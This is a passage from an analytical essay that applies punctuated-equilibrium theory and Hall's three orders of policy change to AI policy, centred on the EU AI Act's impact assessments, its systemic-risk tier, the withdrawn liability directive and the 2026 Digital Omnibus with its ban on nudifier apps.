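Only the space programme looks like a punctuation as the theory describes it. In British data, researchers traced about half of the apparent punctuations to accounting changes or to decisions that hardly anyone noticed. When Epp and Baumgartner then excluded the American categories that seemed most likely to mislead, the shape of the distribution barely changed.

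That result supports the pattern but reveals little about its cause. Pooling stable programmes with volatile ones can produce a distribution with a tall peak and heavy tails even if each programme's changes follow a normal curve. Budget figures also contain no information about images or venues. The large datasets are strong evidence that governments respond unevenly to the world around them, but the evidence that a new image and a new venue set off the big changes still comes mainly from case histories such as that of nuclear power.

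### Counting AI bills

There is much less evidence on AI. In the Niskanen Center's podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Heonuk Ha reported finding 204 AI bills in Congress from 2021 to 2024. Ha had found few before 2021 and recalled a surge around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. On the same programme, Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 AI bills in state legislatures from 2018 to 2022.

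An average doesn't show the year-to-year changes that the theory is about. The two studies used different sources, so their totals are not comparable. Neither study counted hearings, and both end before the 2025 moratorium vote and the 2026 shutdown bill. Ha said that very few of the federal bills passed, so the figure measures attention more than policy.

Even perfect yearly figures would cover far too few years. Four yearly totals give three changes, and any three changes that are not all equal have a kurtosis of exactly 1.5. Extending the series to 2026 gives five changes, whose kurtosis can be at most 3.25, barely above the normal distribution's 3. L-kurtosis can instead reach its maximum of 1 after four years without change and one jump of any size.

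Percentages are also misleading when a series starts near zero. An increase from 2 bills to 20 is a rise of 900 per cent, while an increase from 200 to 218 is a rise of 9 per cent, though both add 18 bills. Budget researchers avoid these problems by pooling dozens of categories over decades, but AI is only one category. The better test for AI is the older, historical method of dating the changes in image, venue and policy and checking whether they happened in the order the theory predicts.

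If positive feedback were increasing attention across the country, states should have been copying one another's laws, but Parinandi's study found no sign of this up to 2022. Parinandi expected more copying later and warned that the study's method cannot distinguish copying from states acting independently at the same time.

### Whether AI had a monopoly to break

The theory's account of sudden change assumes an established arrangement that critics can break up. In the 1950s, nuclear power had an agency, a congressional committee and a popular image. American AI policy in the late 2010s also had an image, of growth and security, which appears in Schiff's documents. But no single agency was in charge, and no committee had exclusive control, which several still dispute. On the Niskanen Center's programme, Parinandi contrasted AI with electricity, which some American towns were already regulating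 in the early twentieth century, and said that politicians in both parties were letting industry set the terms of the debate. AI seems to have had a dominant image and influential companies but no policy monopoly.

Political scientists have a separate account of policy communities that are still forming. At first, people in different venues raise their own problems and remedies without engaging with one another's. As the community matures, they converge on a common list, even if they disagree about the items on it.

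Germany's debate about AI between November 2017 and November 2019 suggests that a frame can be dominant before any group has a policy monopoly to defend. Newspapers, members of parliament and participants in a government consultation mostly raised the same issues, especially technology, commerce and education, but connected them to different remedies. Members of parliament talked most about investment and about information and training, while newspapers gave more space to regulation and to voluntary action by companies. After the government adopted a national AI strategy in late 2018, regulation became more prominent in both parliament and the press. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) found that most participants in the debate focused on innovation rather than civil rights, and that the national government had difficulty steering the agenda.

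The surge of AI bills after 2022 may therefore show a new policy area forming. Calling it a punctuation assumes an earlier equilibrium, which is hard to find. The distinction matters for explaining why governments aren't considering a particular option. Insiders keep options out of a policy monopoly, but in a new area an option may be missing because nobody has developed it yet or because its supporters are working in another venue.

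A policy monopoly could still have formed. Baumgartner and Jones describe waves of enthusiasm, in which governments build institutions around a promising technology, and waves of criticism that later destroy those institutions. If the Senate had accepted the 2025 moratorium, it would have closed state legislatures as venues for ten years while interest in AI was high, leaving critics of the industry with far fewer places to make their case. Officials who regulate medicine, policing or employment also deal with AI, and some of those fields have long-established policy communities, so the theory may apply better to AI in hospitals than to AI as a whole.

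### What would count against the theory

A theory that covers both stability and upheaval risks fitting any outcome. Baumgartner and colleagues say of their work on budgets that they would have to question whether the theory applied if punctuations failed to appear at every level of spending and in every period. They also accept that the theory can't predict which issue will change next, so a failed forecast about AI would be little evidence against it.

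Steady, proportionate change would seriously weaken the explanation based on thresholds and monopolies. Governments might, for example, add a few duties for AI developers each year, roughly in line with the number of serious incidents. One careful government that did this would be an exception. If most did, the sizes of policy changes would be close to normally distributed, without the long stable periods and sudden shifts that thresholds and monopolies are meant to explain.

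If an election led directly to a large change in AI law, without any change in AI's image or the venue where policy is made, it would fit the statistical pattern of long stability and sudden change. But it would contradict the claim that shifts in image and venue cause the sudden changes. Some evidence from other fields is more consistent with that claim. Media coverage and events explained major changes in British spending on cities better than a change of governing party did.

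A change in the image of AI with no change in venue or policy would also count against the theory, but it is hard to know how long to wait for one. Baumgartner and his co-authors say that getting onto the agenda doesn't guarantee a major change, because reforms are often weakened when decisions are made, and critics of pesticides needed about ten years to break up the arrangements they opposed. Without a time limit fixed in advance, a defender of the theory can always say that pressure is still building. The stalled Senate talks of September 2026 could be such a delay, or a case where senators describe AI differently but leave the law as it was.

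## Policy paradigms and the three orders of change

Even if the Senate talks resume and produce a law, the size of the change won't show whether Congress's goals for AI have changed. A legislature could triple the budget for testing AI models because it fears a catastrophe or because it wants customers to trust the products. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, Hall (1993) distinguishes such cases by asking which part of the policy changed. Hall, a political scientist, developed the method to explain how Britain moved from Keynesian to monetarist economic policy in the 1970s and 1980s.

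### Settings, instruments and goals

A policy in this scheme has goals, instruments for reaching them, and settings for those instruments. If the goal is to relieve financial hardship among older people, the instrument may be a state pension, and the setting would be the amount it pays. A first-order change alters only the settings. A second-order change also alters the instruments but keeps the same goals. A third-order change alters all three, including which goal takes priority.

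Britain made first-order changes every year, when the Treasury adjusted taxes, spending and interest rates based on the previous year's results. Second-order changes were less common. One began when public spending in 1974–75 apparently rose by £4.9 billion more than published plans and announced changes could explain. The Treasury switched from planning spending by volume to giving departments limits in pounds. Officials had devised these "cash limits" before the Labour government took office and offered them to the chancellor once a suitable problem came up, much as one would expect from Kingdon's model.

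Hall found that officials largely controlled both kinds of change. Business groups and unions petitioned the chancellor before each budget, but the Treasury mostly ignored them.

### How Britain changed its economic goals

The move to monetarism was a third-order change. Hall explains it using the concept of a policy paradigm, the set of shared ideas that determine a policy's goals, its usual instruments and what counts as a problem. He borrowed the term from Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists work within a paradigm for long periods and then replace it in a revolution.

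For most of the post-war period, British officials followed the ideas of John Maynard Keynes. They thought the private economy was unstable and that governments should adjust taxes and spending to limit unemployment. Monetarists thought the private economy was stable and blamed inflation on excessive growth in the money supply. In their view, unemployment would settle at a "natural rate" that the government's budget could not change.

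In the early 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. Keynesian policy had relied on a trade-off between the two, so its supporters could neither predict nor fully explain this. Hall calls such events anomalies and traces a series of mistakes to them. In 1973 the government underestimated inflation and made it worse with cost-of-living agreements on pay. In March 1974 it raised company taxes because the Treasury had misread the effect of higher oil prices, and by the autumn it was giving companies emergency relief. In 1976 it tried to lower the pound slightly and caused a run on the currency, which ended with an International Monetary Fund loan and severe spending cuts.

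Ministers tried to repair the old approach with incomes policies, under which they bargained with the unions over pay. But Keynesian policy had appealed partly because it let a government manage the economy without intervening in such matters. In 1976 the prime minister, James Callaghan, told the Labour Party conference that people used to think a country could spend its way out of recession, and that this option "no longer exists".

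The Treasury also lost its near-monopoly on authority. In 1976, distrustful MPs made the government release details of the Treasury's secret economic model. The next year, Callaghan overruled the Treasury in favour of the Bank of England on several important questions. New research institutes opened, financial firms hired more economists, and newspapers debated monetary theory at length.

Politicians, rather than economists, brought monetarism into British policy, since most British economists were still Keynesians. Margaret Thatcher and a few Conservative allies took it up, partly because it gave them a new argument for things many Conservatives already wanted, such as lower public spending and weaker unions. After winning the 1979 election, Thatcher filled the cabinet's economic committees with supporters of monetarism, made an outside monetarist the Treasury's chief economic adviser and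 promoted sympathetic civil servants. By 1982 the routines of the Treasury and the Bank of England had changed too.

Interests clearly played a large part here, and Hall thinks the failures of the Labour government contributed more to Thatcher's victory than the appeal of monetarism. His best evidence that ideas also mattered is a comparison with Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister elected in 1970 on similar promises. Heath had no alternative theory to fall back on when recession threatened, and he reversed course and stimulated the economy. Thatcher refused to do so, and could use monetarism to justify resisting the pressure. But she had also seen what happened to Heath, as Hall acknowledges, and a comparison of two governments can't show how much of her refusal was due to monetarism and how much to his example.

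### Why a paradigm is more than a frame

Anyone can use a frame, but a paradigm is harder to change because officials build it into forecasting models, budget procedures and promotions, and afterwards few of them notice it. An opposition politician could attack the government with monetarist arguments in a single speech, whereas changing how the Treasury worked took an election, control over appointments and about three years.

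The British case also shows that a government's policy instruments are a poor guide to its paradigm. Labour adopted monetary targets in 1976, but its ministers still felt responsible for unemployment and believed in incomes policies, so Hall calls them "unbelieving monetarists". Thatcher's government had all but abandoned strict monetary targets by 1985 because officials found them unworkable. Hall treats this as a second-order change, since the government's goals stayed the same.

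A minister who starts to describe AI as a possible catastrophe has changed frames, but the ministry's economists may still score every proposal by its effect on investment. They would then count licensing as a cost with few measurable benefits, and might drop it from the list of options before the minister sees it.

### A test for the order of a change

The table applies the three orders to invented AI policies. In the first case, whether the law covers a model depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

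| Order of change | Invented case | Signs that it is of this order | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The government raises the threshold for compulsory safety tests from 10^25 operations to 10^26 | The duties, the agency and the stated aims are the same, and only the number is new | The agency also gains new powers, or justifies the number by a new ranking of aims |
| Second | Companies need a licence before they release a model, where previously they needed an audit afterwards | There are new powers, forms and staff, but officials judge applications by the old aims | Officials regularly refuse licences at a cost to growth that they would once have thought unacceptable |
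| Third | Reducing risk replaces growth as the overriding aim | The law has a new purpose, the agency measures success differently, other experts hold the senior posts, and safety wins when the aims conflict | Speeches and mission statements change, but growth still wins when the aims conflict |

The order of a change describes what changed, and may have little to do with how much the change matters. Raising the threshold in a testing law is a first-order change, but if nobody trains a model above the new threshold, the law applies to no one.

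Goals are the hardest part of policy to observe, because almost every government says it wants both growth and safety. A government shows which it ranks higher when the two conflict, for instance when a profitable model fails a safety test and its developer threatens to move abroad. Thatcher's government faced a similar conflict between reducing inflation and protecting jobs as unemployment rose. A single refusal to give in to a developer could be a reaction to a scandal, so a series of decisions is better evidence, especially if it includes some that newspapers didn't cover.

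Researchers should classify a change by its content before they look at how it came about. Hall's theory predicts that officials will settle first- and second-order changes among themselves, while a third-order change will follow anomalies, a public argument and a shift in authority. Researchers who count the public argument as proof of a third-order change can't test that prediction, because no case could contradict it.

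An accident is not necessarily an anomaly, because officials who believe that customers will force AI companies to make safe products can blame it on one careless company. They would find it much harder to explain why careful companies with satisfied customers kept releasing dangerous models.

### Do goals have to change suddenly?

In *Putting policy paradigms in their place*, Princen and 't Hart (2014) argue that Hall's explanation works only if rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that nobody can combine parts of them without contradiction. A government that accepts one part of the new paradigm then has to accept the rest, so one paradigm's supporters have to remove the other's from power. Princen and 't Hart were replying to Pierre-Marc Daigneault, who agrees that a paradigm should be internally consistent but doubts that it must be incompatible with its rivals.

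A policy can mix paradigms. Daigneault (2015), in *Ideas and Welfare Reform in Saskatchewan*, used interviews with people involved in a reform of social assistance in the Canadian province to compare their ideas with three paradigms: entitlement, which treats assistance as a right; workfare, which demands work in exchange for it; and activation, which aims to help people into jobs. The reform was closest to activation but shared some features with the other two.

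The history of vocational training in Germany suggests that an institution's purpose can also change gradually. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, traces the training system to a law that an authoritarian government passed in 1897. The law was meant to support independent craftsmen as a counterweight to a revolutionary working-class movement, and it gave unions no role. By the late twentieth century, the system was central to cooperation between employers and unions. Germany had lost two world wars and changed regimes several times, but the most important revisions happened outside these upheavals, as different groups came to support the system and adapted it to their own purposes.

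One way this happens is layering, in which a government adds new aims or rules to an existing policy without removing the old ones. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a summary of work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen, stresses that the additions gradually alter the status and structure of the original institution. Schiff's US documents show an early form of layering, since they add ethical aims to the aim of growth but rarely displace it. A government could amend a law promoting AI to add a duty to test for discrimination, then a duty to report accidents, then a power to suspend a model. Anyone who looked at each amendment separately would see only a minor adjustment and miss the combined effect. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, find this mistake in much of the literature on rich democracies.

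Princen and 't Hart suggest that such findings can be read in two ways: paradigms may change gradually, in which case the term covers almost any consistent set of ideas, or the fields in question may never have had a paradigm in Hall's strict sense. They prefer the narrower meaning, and they expect fields with competing paradigms to change rarely but quickly, with related policies changing together. In other fields, they expect changes that may be fast or slow but are only loosely connected.

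Hall had already limited the idea in a similar way. He expected paradigms mainly in technical fields with a body of specialised knowledge, and thought they would have most influence where experts or long-serving officials were in charge. The narrower meaning is more useful, but if researchers treat every gradual change as proof that there was no paradigm, no gradual change can count against the theory.

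### Inferring ideas from policies

Baumgartner (2014), in *Ideas, paradigms and confusions*, compares this problem to an older debate about corporatism, a system in which governments bargain with national organisations of workers and employers. Scholars had defined the system by both its causes and its results, so when bargaining broke down in a country, they could say that the country had never been corporatist. Researchers who identify a paradigm from the policies it supposedly produced likewise assume the link they are trying to show.

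Baumgartner would rather drop the category of paradigms and study ideas of every strength. He calls paradigms "ideas on steroids", and most policies, such as crop subsidies or merit pay for teachers, have rival ideas behind them. *Paradigms and Practice* similarly objects that the concept exaggerates how coherent policymaking is and encourages scholars to treat their own label as a real thing. The British case is vulnerable to this objection because Thatcher's ministers had political reasons for adopting monetarism and gave up its main technique within a few years.

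Researchers can avoid this circularity in practice by measuring ideas, the people who hold them and policies separately. Baumgartner reports that he and his colleagues did this for the death penalty, tracking the arguments separately from the policy. Daigneault does something similar with interviews, though people who look back on a reform may describe their earlier ideas in light of what happened. For AI, better evidence would be internal guidance, economic models and job descriptions that officials wrote before a new law was under consideration.

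Another difficulty is that failure doesn't always bring a new paradigm. Blyth (2012), in *Paradigms and Paradox*, argues that the 2008 financial crisis should have led to third-order change but did not. Pemberton, in *Why Waste a Good Crisis?*, contrasts 2008 with the crash of 1929 and the troubles of the 1970s, which both produced a revolution in policy. One possible reply is that critics in 2008 had no alternative as well developed as monetarism. That seems reasonable, but testing it would require someone to judge the alternatives without knowing which one won. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, revise the model so that a paradigm can fail without being replaced wholesale, and a battle of ideas among administrators can matter as much as a political one.

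### Where the two theories disagree

Hall thought that paradigms might help to explain punctuated equilibrium, and his British case fits both theories. But punctuated equilibrium theory is about the size and speed of a policy change, while Hall's is about whether the goals changed. A large, fast change can happen with or without a change in goals, and so can a small, slow one.

| | Goals stay the same | Ranking of goals changes |
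|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Yearly adjustments to British taxes and interest rates | The purpose of German vocational training |
| Sudden | An audit budget that triples after an AI accident (invented) | Britain's move to monetarism |

The tripled audit budget is a punctuation, and a surge of attention would be enough to explain it. Hall would call it a first-order change, however large, and would expect officials to manage it without losing authority. He would also expect the goals to stay the same after many such changes, because in his account first- and second-order changes don't add up to a third-order one.

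The German case fits neither theory well. Hall did not expect small revisions to add up to a change in goals, and a researcher who looked only for large yearly changes would miss the shift.

The theories also disagree about causes. Hall argues that goals change only after an anomaly and a failure, while Baumgartner and Jones argue that a new image and a more sympathetic venue are enough. Baumgartner's *Ideas and Policy Change* (2013) compares the distributions of budget changes at three levels of aggregation and finds them so similar that a single process may produce both small and large changes. This is some evidence against Hall's view that they come from separate processes, but budgets don't record goals, so the comparison can't show whether changes of goals have separate causes.

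AI policy is highly technical, which is one of Hall's conditions for a paradigm, but few governments have officials who have spent a career on it. If Princen and 't Hart are right about such fields, a legislature could adopt a power to shut down dangerous models within months without changing its growth targets, research funding or hiring rules.

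## How a legal form fixed the options: the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Yet the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated what people use AI for and had no separate rules for such models. The Commission recorded which options it had compared before drafting the law, so the Act is a good case for checking how much the framing of AI shaped those options.

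### From trust to product safety

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper subtitled "a European approach to excellence and trust". By excellence it meant funding for research, investment and cooperation between member states, and by trust it meant legal requirements that would protect citizens' rights and so make them confident enough to use AI. The White Paper combined the bias and innovation frames, since protecting people would also increase demand for AI. Pham and Davies found the same two problems when they worked back from the documents' proposals to the problems they implied.

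The ideas about trust came largely from a group of 52 experts, who drew up seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. To turn these into law, the Commission needed requirements that a company could meet and an inspector could check. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) settles on five, covering data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. It rejects others, including environmental and societal well-being, gender equality, privacy and effective redress. Data protection law already covered privacy. The other omissions suit a law that relies on inspection, because it is harder to certify that a product is good for society than to document its training data before a sale.

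The AI Act is modelled on EU product law, which covers toys, lifts and machinery. Under that law, legislators set broad requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer then shows that its product complies, sometimes with an outside inspector, and adds a CE mark that allows sales throughout the EU. National authorities monitor products once they are on sale. A company selling software to rank job applicants would go through much the same steps. A rejected applicant, who neither makes nor buys the software, has no obvious role in this process. The 2021 proposal gave such people no right to complain to a regulator, but Parliament and the member states later added one.

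### Six problems and five options

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) names six problems. Some AI systems endanger safety, some endanger fundamental rights, and authorities find it hard to enforce existing law against them. As a result, companies are unsure of the law, distrust slows the adoption of AI, and national governments may write conflicting rules that fragment the single market. Because harm to people contributes to harm to the market, officials could defend the same rule as protecting either one.

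They compared five options.

| Option | What it would do | The Commission's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for trustworthy AI | No legal certainty, and an uncertain effect on trust |
| 2 | Write separate rules for particular sectors or uses | Rules would arrive only after concerns had emerged, and might be inconsistent |
| 3 | Impose mandatory requirements on high-risk uses | Targets the cases where trust matters most, at a cost of €100 million to €500 million |
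| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other uses to option 3 | The preferred option, with the same compulsory costs |
| 4 | Impose the same requirements on all AI | Little extra trust, at a cost of about €3 billion |

The Commission preferred option 3+ because it thought the safeguards proportionate and the costs as low as possible. Its cost estimate depended heavily on the share of AI systems that would count as high-risk. Officials assumed that an average system cost €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, which they put at 4 to 5 per cent (the figures give a little less). They expected companies to invest at most €65 billion in AI in the EU in 2025, so rules for every system, as in option 4, would cost about €3 billion. They then estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the cost to a few hundred million euros under option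 3+. Option 3+ was almost bound to be cheaper than option 4 because its mandatory rules covered fewer systems. The Commission estimated the high-risk share before legislators had decided which uses were high-risk.

The €170,000 figure also shows what kind of AI the officials had in mind. A footnote says that most AI systems at the time were rule-based, meaning they followed instructions written by programmers. That may well have been true, but the largest language models of 2021 cost far more to develop and had no single use. The summary begins by calling AI "an emerging general-purpose technology", but all the options that follow are about applications.

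More than 1,200 organisations and individuals responded to the White Paper. Industry and public authorities mostly agreed with limiting compulsory rules to high-risk uses, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to disagree. Stricter coverage was a real option, because officials assessed it and gave reasons for rejecting it.

### What the list left out

In the section on options discarded early, the Commission wrote that it had discarded none "from the outset". A long table of rejected alternatives follows, including complete bans on remote biometric identification in public places (such as live facial recognition), on predictive policing, and on AI in border control and in allocating social security benefits.

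The Commission also rejected a compulsory assessment of the effects of high-risk AI on fundamental rights. Outsiders, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, had proposed one, and Canada and the United States had versions of it. The Commission's reason was that data protection law already required a similar assessment, so the rejection is weak evidence that a frame excluded the option. Parliament later pressed for the assessment, and the final Act requires certain organisations to carry one out before they use high-risk AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the duty will apply from December 2027 and that the Commission is consulting on a template.

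Even the table of rejected policies omits a licence for developing a powerful model, a limit on a model's capabilities and a pause in development. The Commission had left liability to a separate law. But the absence of licences and limits is weak evidence of a non-decision unless somebody shows that outsiders asked for them during the consultation.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments before publication, thought the list of options was too short. In December 2020 it gave the draft a negative opinion, later published with its second opinion (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). The Board objected that officials had concentrated on the legal form of the options and said too little about their content. It wanted to know why they had chosen the four prohibited practices, how they had defined high risk, and what the alternatives were. The Commission appears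 to have published its table of rejected alternatives in response. The Board approved the revised draft in March 2021 but still found the cost figures poorly justified.

The Board came close to saying that the choice of legal form had dominated the debate. Officials had asked whether the rules should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether they should cover one sector or all, before working out what the rules should require. But the Board also worked partly within the innovation frame. It asked whether small companies could afford to comply and whether developers would leave Europe, and neither of its opinions mentions general-purpose models.

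The 302 consultation responses that Bakiner studied were comments on a proposal the Commission had already drafted. The groups that responded disagreed with lawmakers over the ideal form of oversight, which shows that other forms had supporters. But many of those supporters may have spoken up only after they could read the proposal, so their disagreement doesn't show that the Commission ignored them when it chose.

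### Where general-purpose models fitted

The 2021 proposal classified systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose. This worked for hiring software but not for a model that can also write code, translate and answer questions about chemistry. The model's developer could say it had no particular purpose. A small company that built a hiring tool on top of it would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including those for training data the company had never seen.

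Critics noticed this quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, raised the issue of general-purpose systems in its August 2021 response to the proposal. The legislative texts then changed several times.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states | Selling a general-purpose system does not in itself bring the provider under the Act |
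| December 2022 | The Council's agreed position | Some high-risk requirements apply to systems that others could put to high-risk uses, once the Commission has settled the details |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Developers of "foundation models" must assess and reduce risks, manage their data and register the model |
| November 2023 | Joint paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, at first without penalties |
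| December 2023 | Political agreement, which became law in 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all models, and extra duties for those with "systemic risk" |

Member states were ready to put duties on general-purpose AI before the public had used ChatGPT. National ambassadors approved the Council's text in November 2022, before OpenAI released the chatbot on the 30th, so its release can't explain the whole change. The older argument about who in the supply chain should bear the regulatory burden was enough to get the option drafted.

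After ChatGPT, both the reason for regulating and the object of the rules changed. The Council had treated a general-purpose system as a possible component of a high-risk product, but Parliament regulated the model itself, whatever anyone built with it. In April 2023, the members of Parliament leading the negotiations responded to an open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful systems. They said they shared some of its concerns and promised rules tailored to foundation models. Their response fits the catastrophic-risk frame, although they were also worried about copyright, disinformation and the market power of American companies.

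The French, German and Italian governments then used the Act's original design to argue against rules for models. They said the law was supposed to regulate applications of AI, where the risks lay. They preferred a code of conduct, an instrument the Commission had proposed in 2021 for AI that was not high-risk. France and Germany each had a promising model developer at home, so an economic motive explains their position at least as well as a belief about where risk lies. Still, the Act's focus on uses gave them a principle to cite, and their opponents had to explain why models deserved an exception.

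The final agreement made the exception and kept a version of the codes. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies can follow a code of practice to show they comply, but the duties are binding. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "significant impact on the Union market", so it addresses even the fear of engineered pathogens in terms of effects on the market.

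The tier was added late but has become important. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model developers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. According to Uuk, civil society groups complain that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results, which a regulator designed to inspect finished products might not have thought to do.

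### The law that was supposed to cover liability

The Commission had separated liability from the AI Act in 2021, so nobody compared the Act with a strong liability law as ways of dealing with the same harm. The Board had requested something close to that comparison in its first opinion, when it asked officials to consider whether high compliance costs changed the best balance between regulation and liability.

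The separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, followed in September 2022. Its purpose was to help people who had suffered harm but could not prove how an opaque AI system had caused it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compares three options:

- easing the victim's burden of proof
- easing it and also making operators of certain risky systems liable without any fault, possibly with compulsory insurance
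- easing it now and reviewing the case for no-fault liability later

Parliament had passed a resolution on AI liability in October 2020. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022) criticised the Commission for failing to discuss a measure in that resolution, a complete reversal of the burden of proof, which would require the company to show that it was not at fault. The Board also thought the first and third options on the list looked identical, since legislators could review any law later, so there were in effect only two. It asked for "genuine and credible alternatives". In response, the Commission eventually added an annex explaining how it had taken Parliament's resolution into account.

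Here an elected institution had proposed an option, and officials left it out of the comparison without explaining why. That is stronger evidence of a non-decision than anything in the file on the AI Act itself. The Commission's stated goal was to give victims of AI the same protection as victims of other technologies, and in many countries a full reversal would have given them more protection than that. Officials may have left the option out because they thought it irrelevant to that goal, or because they expected member states to refuse it.

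The assessment quantified the directive's benefits to the market but not to victims. Officials predicted that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the AI market by making the law clearer and more uniform. They had a fair reason not to estimate the reduction in uncompensated harm, since most of the systems in question were not yet on sale and there were no data on damage.

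In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised law on defective products, which covers software and AI, had already passed, so some victims still gained. The withdrawal came as European leaders were turning against regulation in general, but the proposal was already weak before then. In 2022 the Board had noted that businesses were less positive than other groups and that member states had not taken part in the tailored consultations.

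### Competitiveness and the Digital Omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a well-known report for the Commission arguing that excessive regulation was holding back European companies. Two months later EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission has put forward ten "omnibus" packages of amendments since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

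The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) shifts the focus from AI's effects on people to the AI Act's effects on companies. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems, and many governments had not appointed enforcement authorities. The Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until standards or other aids were ready, with deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. It also proposed dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI and letting some providers skip registering their systems.

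The delay can be explained without reference to framing, because a law that relies on technical standards can't work well without them. A government devoted to fundamental rights might have postponed it too. The missing standards don't explain the registration change or the lighter treatment for medium-sized companies, since they required neither. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the change to staff training accounted for more than half of the promised savings, at €222.75 million a year out of a maximum of €429.5 million.

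The Commission compared five policy options in 2021 but none for its 2025 amendments. It described the amendments as technical and said that no policy options could "meaningfully be tested and compared". Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidelines require an impact assessment whenever there is a choice between alternatives. Because the Commission called the problem one of implementation, it made no comparison and left no record of rejected alternatives like the one the Board had obtained in 2021.

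The Commission's description had kept some alternatives out of its own papers, but it did not stop Parliament and the Council from soon finding them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the origin of each provision. Parliament and the Council both rejected the Commission's conditional timetable and chose fixed dates. Parliament insisted on keeping a duty to support staff training, in a weaker form. Both institutions tightened the conditions under which companies may process sensitive personal data to look for bias.

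Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. High-risk systems such as hiring software must comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. Machinery makers will instead follow requirements that the Commission is to add to the law for their sector.

### A ban added to a simplification law

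The omnibus also contains a new prohibition, although the law is meant to reduce burdens. At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature, and users began generating sexualised pictures of real women and children. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* cites an estimate by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone.

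MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that by 15 January, 57 members of Parliament from the centre-right to the far left had asked the Commission to ban "nudifier" apps under the AI Act. The members drafting Parliament's position left the ban out of their first version, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Then France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package unless it included a ban, and the Council added one on 10 March. Around the same time, the Commission confirmed in a letter that existing EU law, including the AI Act, did not prohibit systems capable of producing the images these apps make. Parliament adopted a position that included a ban later in March.

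Most of this fits Kingdon's account of policy change. There was a scandal, a solution that fitted an existing list of prohibited practices, and a bill that governments wanted to pass before August, when the high-risk duties were due to start. The ban's supporters needed a bill to attach it to and enough votes to delay that bill, but they didn't have to win an argument about whether Europe regulated too much.

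The case counts against a strong version of the claim that frames decide which options governments consider, because a prohibition passed even though simplification remained the official purpose throughout. The frame did affect how legislators justified the ban. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe such images as sexual violence, but add that a ban will make companies' obligations clearer, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". Parliament's two lead negotiators also presented the law differently, in statements quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right told entrepreneurs that Europe was pressing the pause button and cutting red tape, while Michael McNamara of the liberal group spoke of preserving the Act's structure and protecting women from humiliation.

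### How large the changes were

The test of the three orders of change gives most of these steps a lower rank than the politics around them would suggest.

| Step | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From ethics guidelines to the AI Act, 2019–2024 | Second | Binding duties and inspections replaced voluntary principles, but trust and uptake were already the aims |
| Systemic-risk tier, 2023 | Second | New duties and powers over models, layered on a law about uses |
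| Withdrawal of the liability directive, 2025 | None | The Commission abandoned a new instrument that had never become law |
| Delay of the high-risk duties, 2026 | First | The duties stay and the dates move |
| Nudifier ban, 2026 | First | An existing list of prohibitions becomes longer |

The ban is a debatable case, since it drastically affects the companies that sell such apps. As a change to the AI Act, though, it extends the reach of an existing instrument.

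Critics disagree about how far the omnibus went. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way of buying time. The European consumer organisation BEUC says the Commission's proposal went far beyond the targeted changes it had promised. Raposo's reading fits the table better, because the requirements for most high-risk systems survive. That reading would be weaker if the EU postponed them again in 2027 with the standards finished, because unfinished standards could no longer explain the delay. The systemic-risk tier is also untested. Nobody will know how the EU ranks safety against growth until the Commission has to decide whether to keep a popular model off the market.

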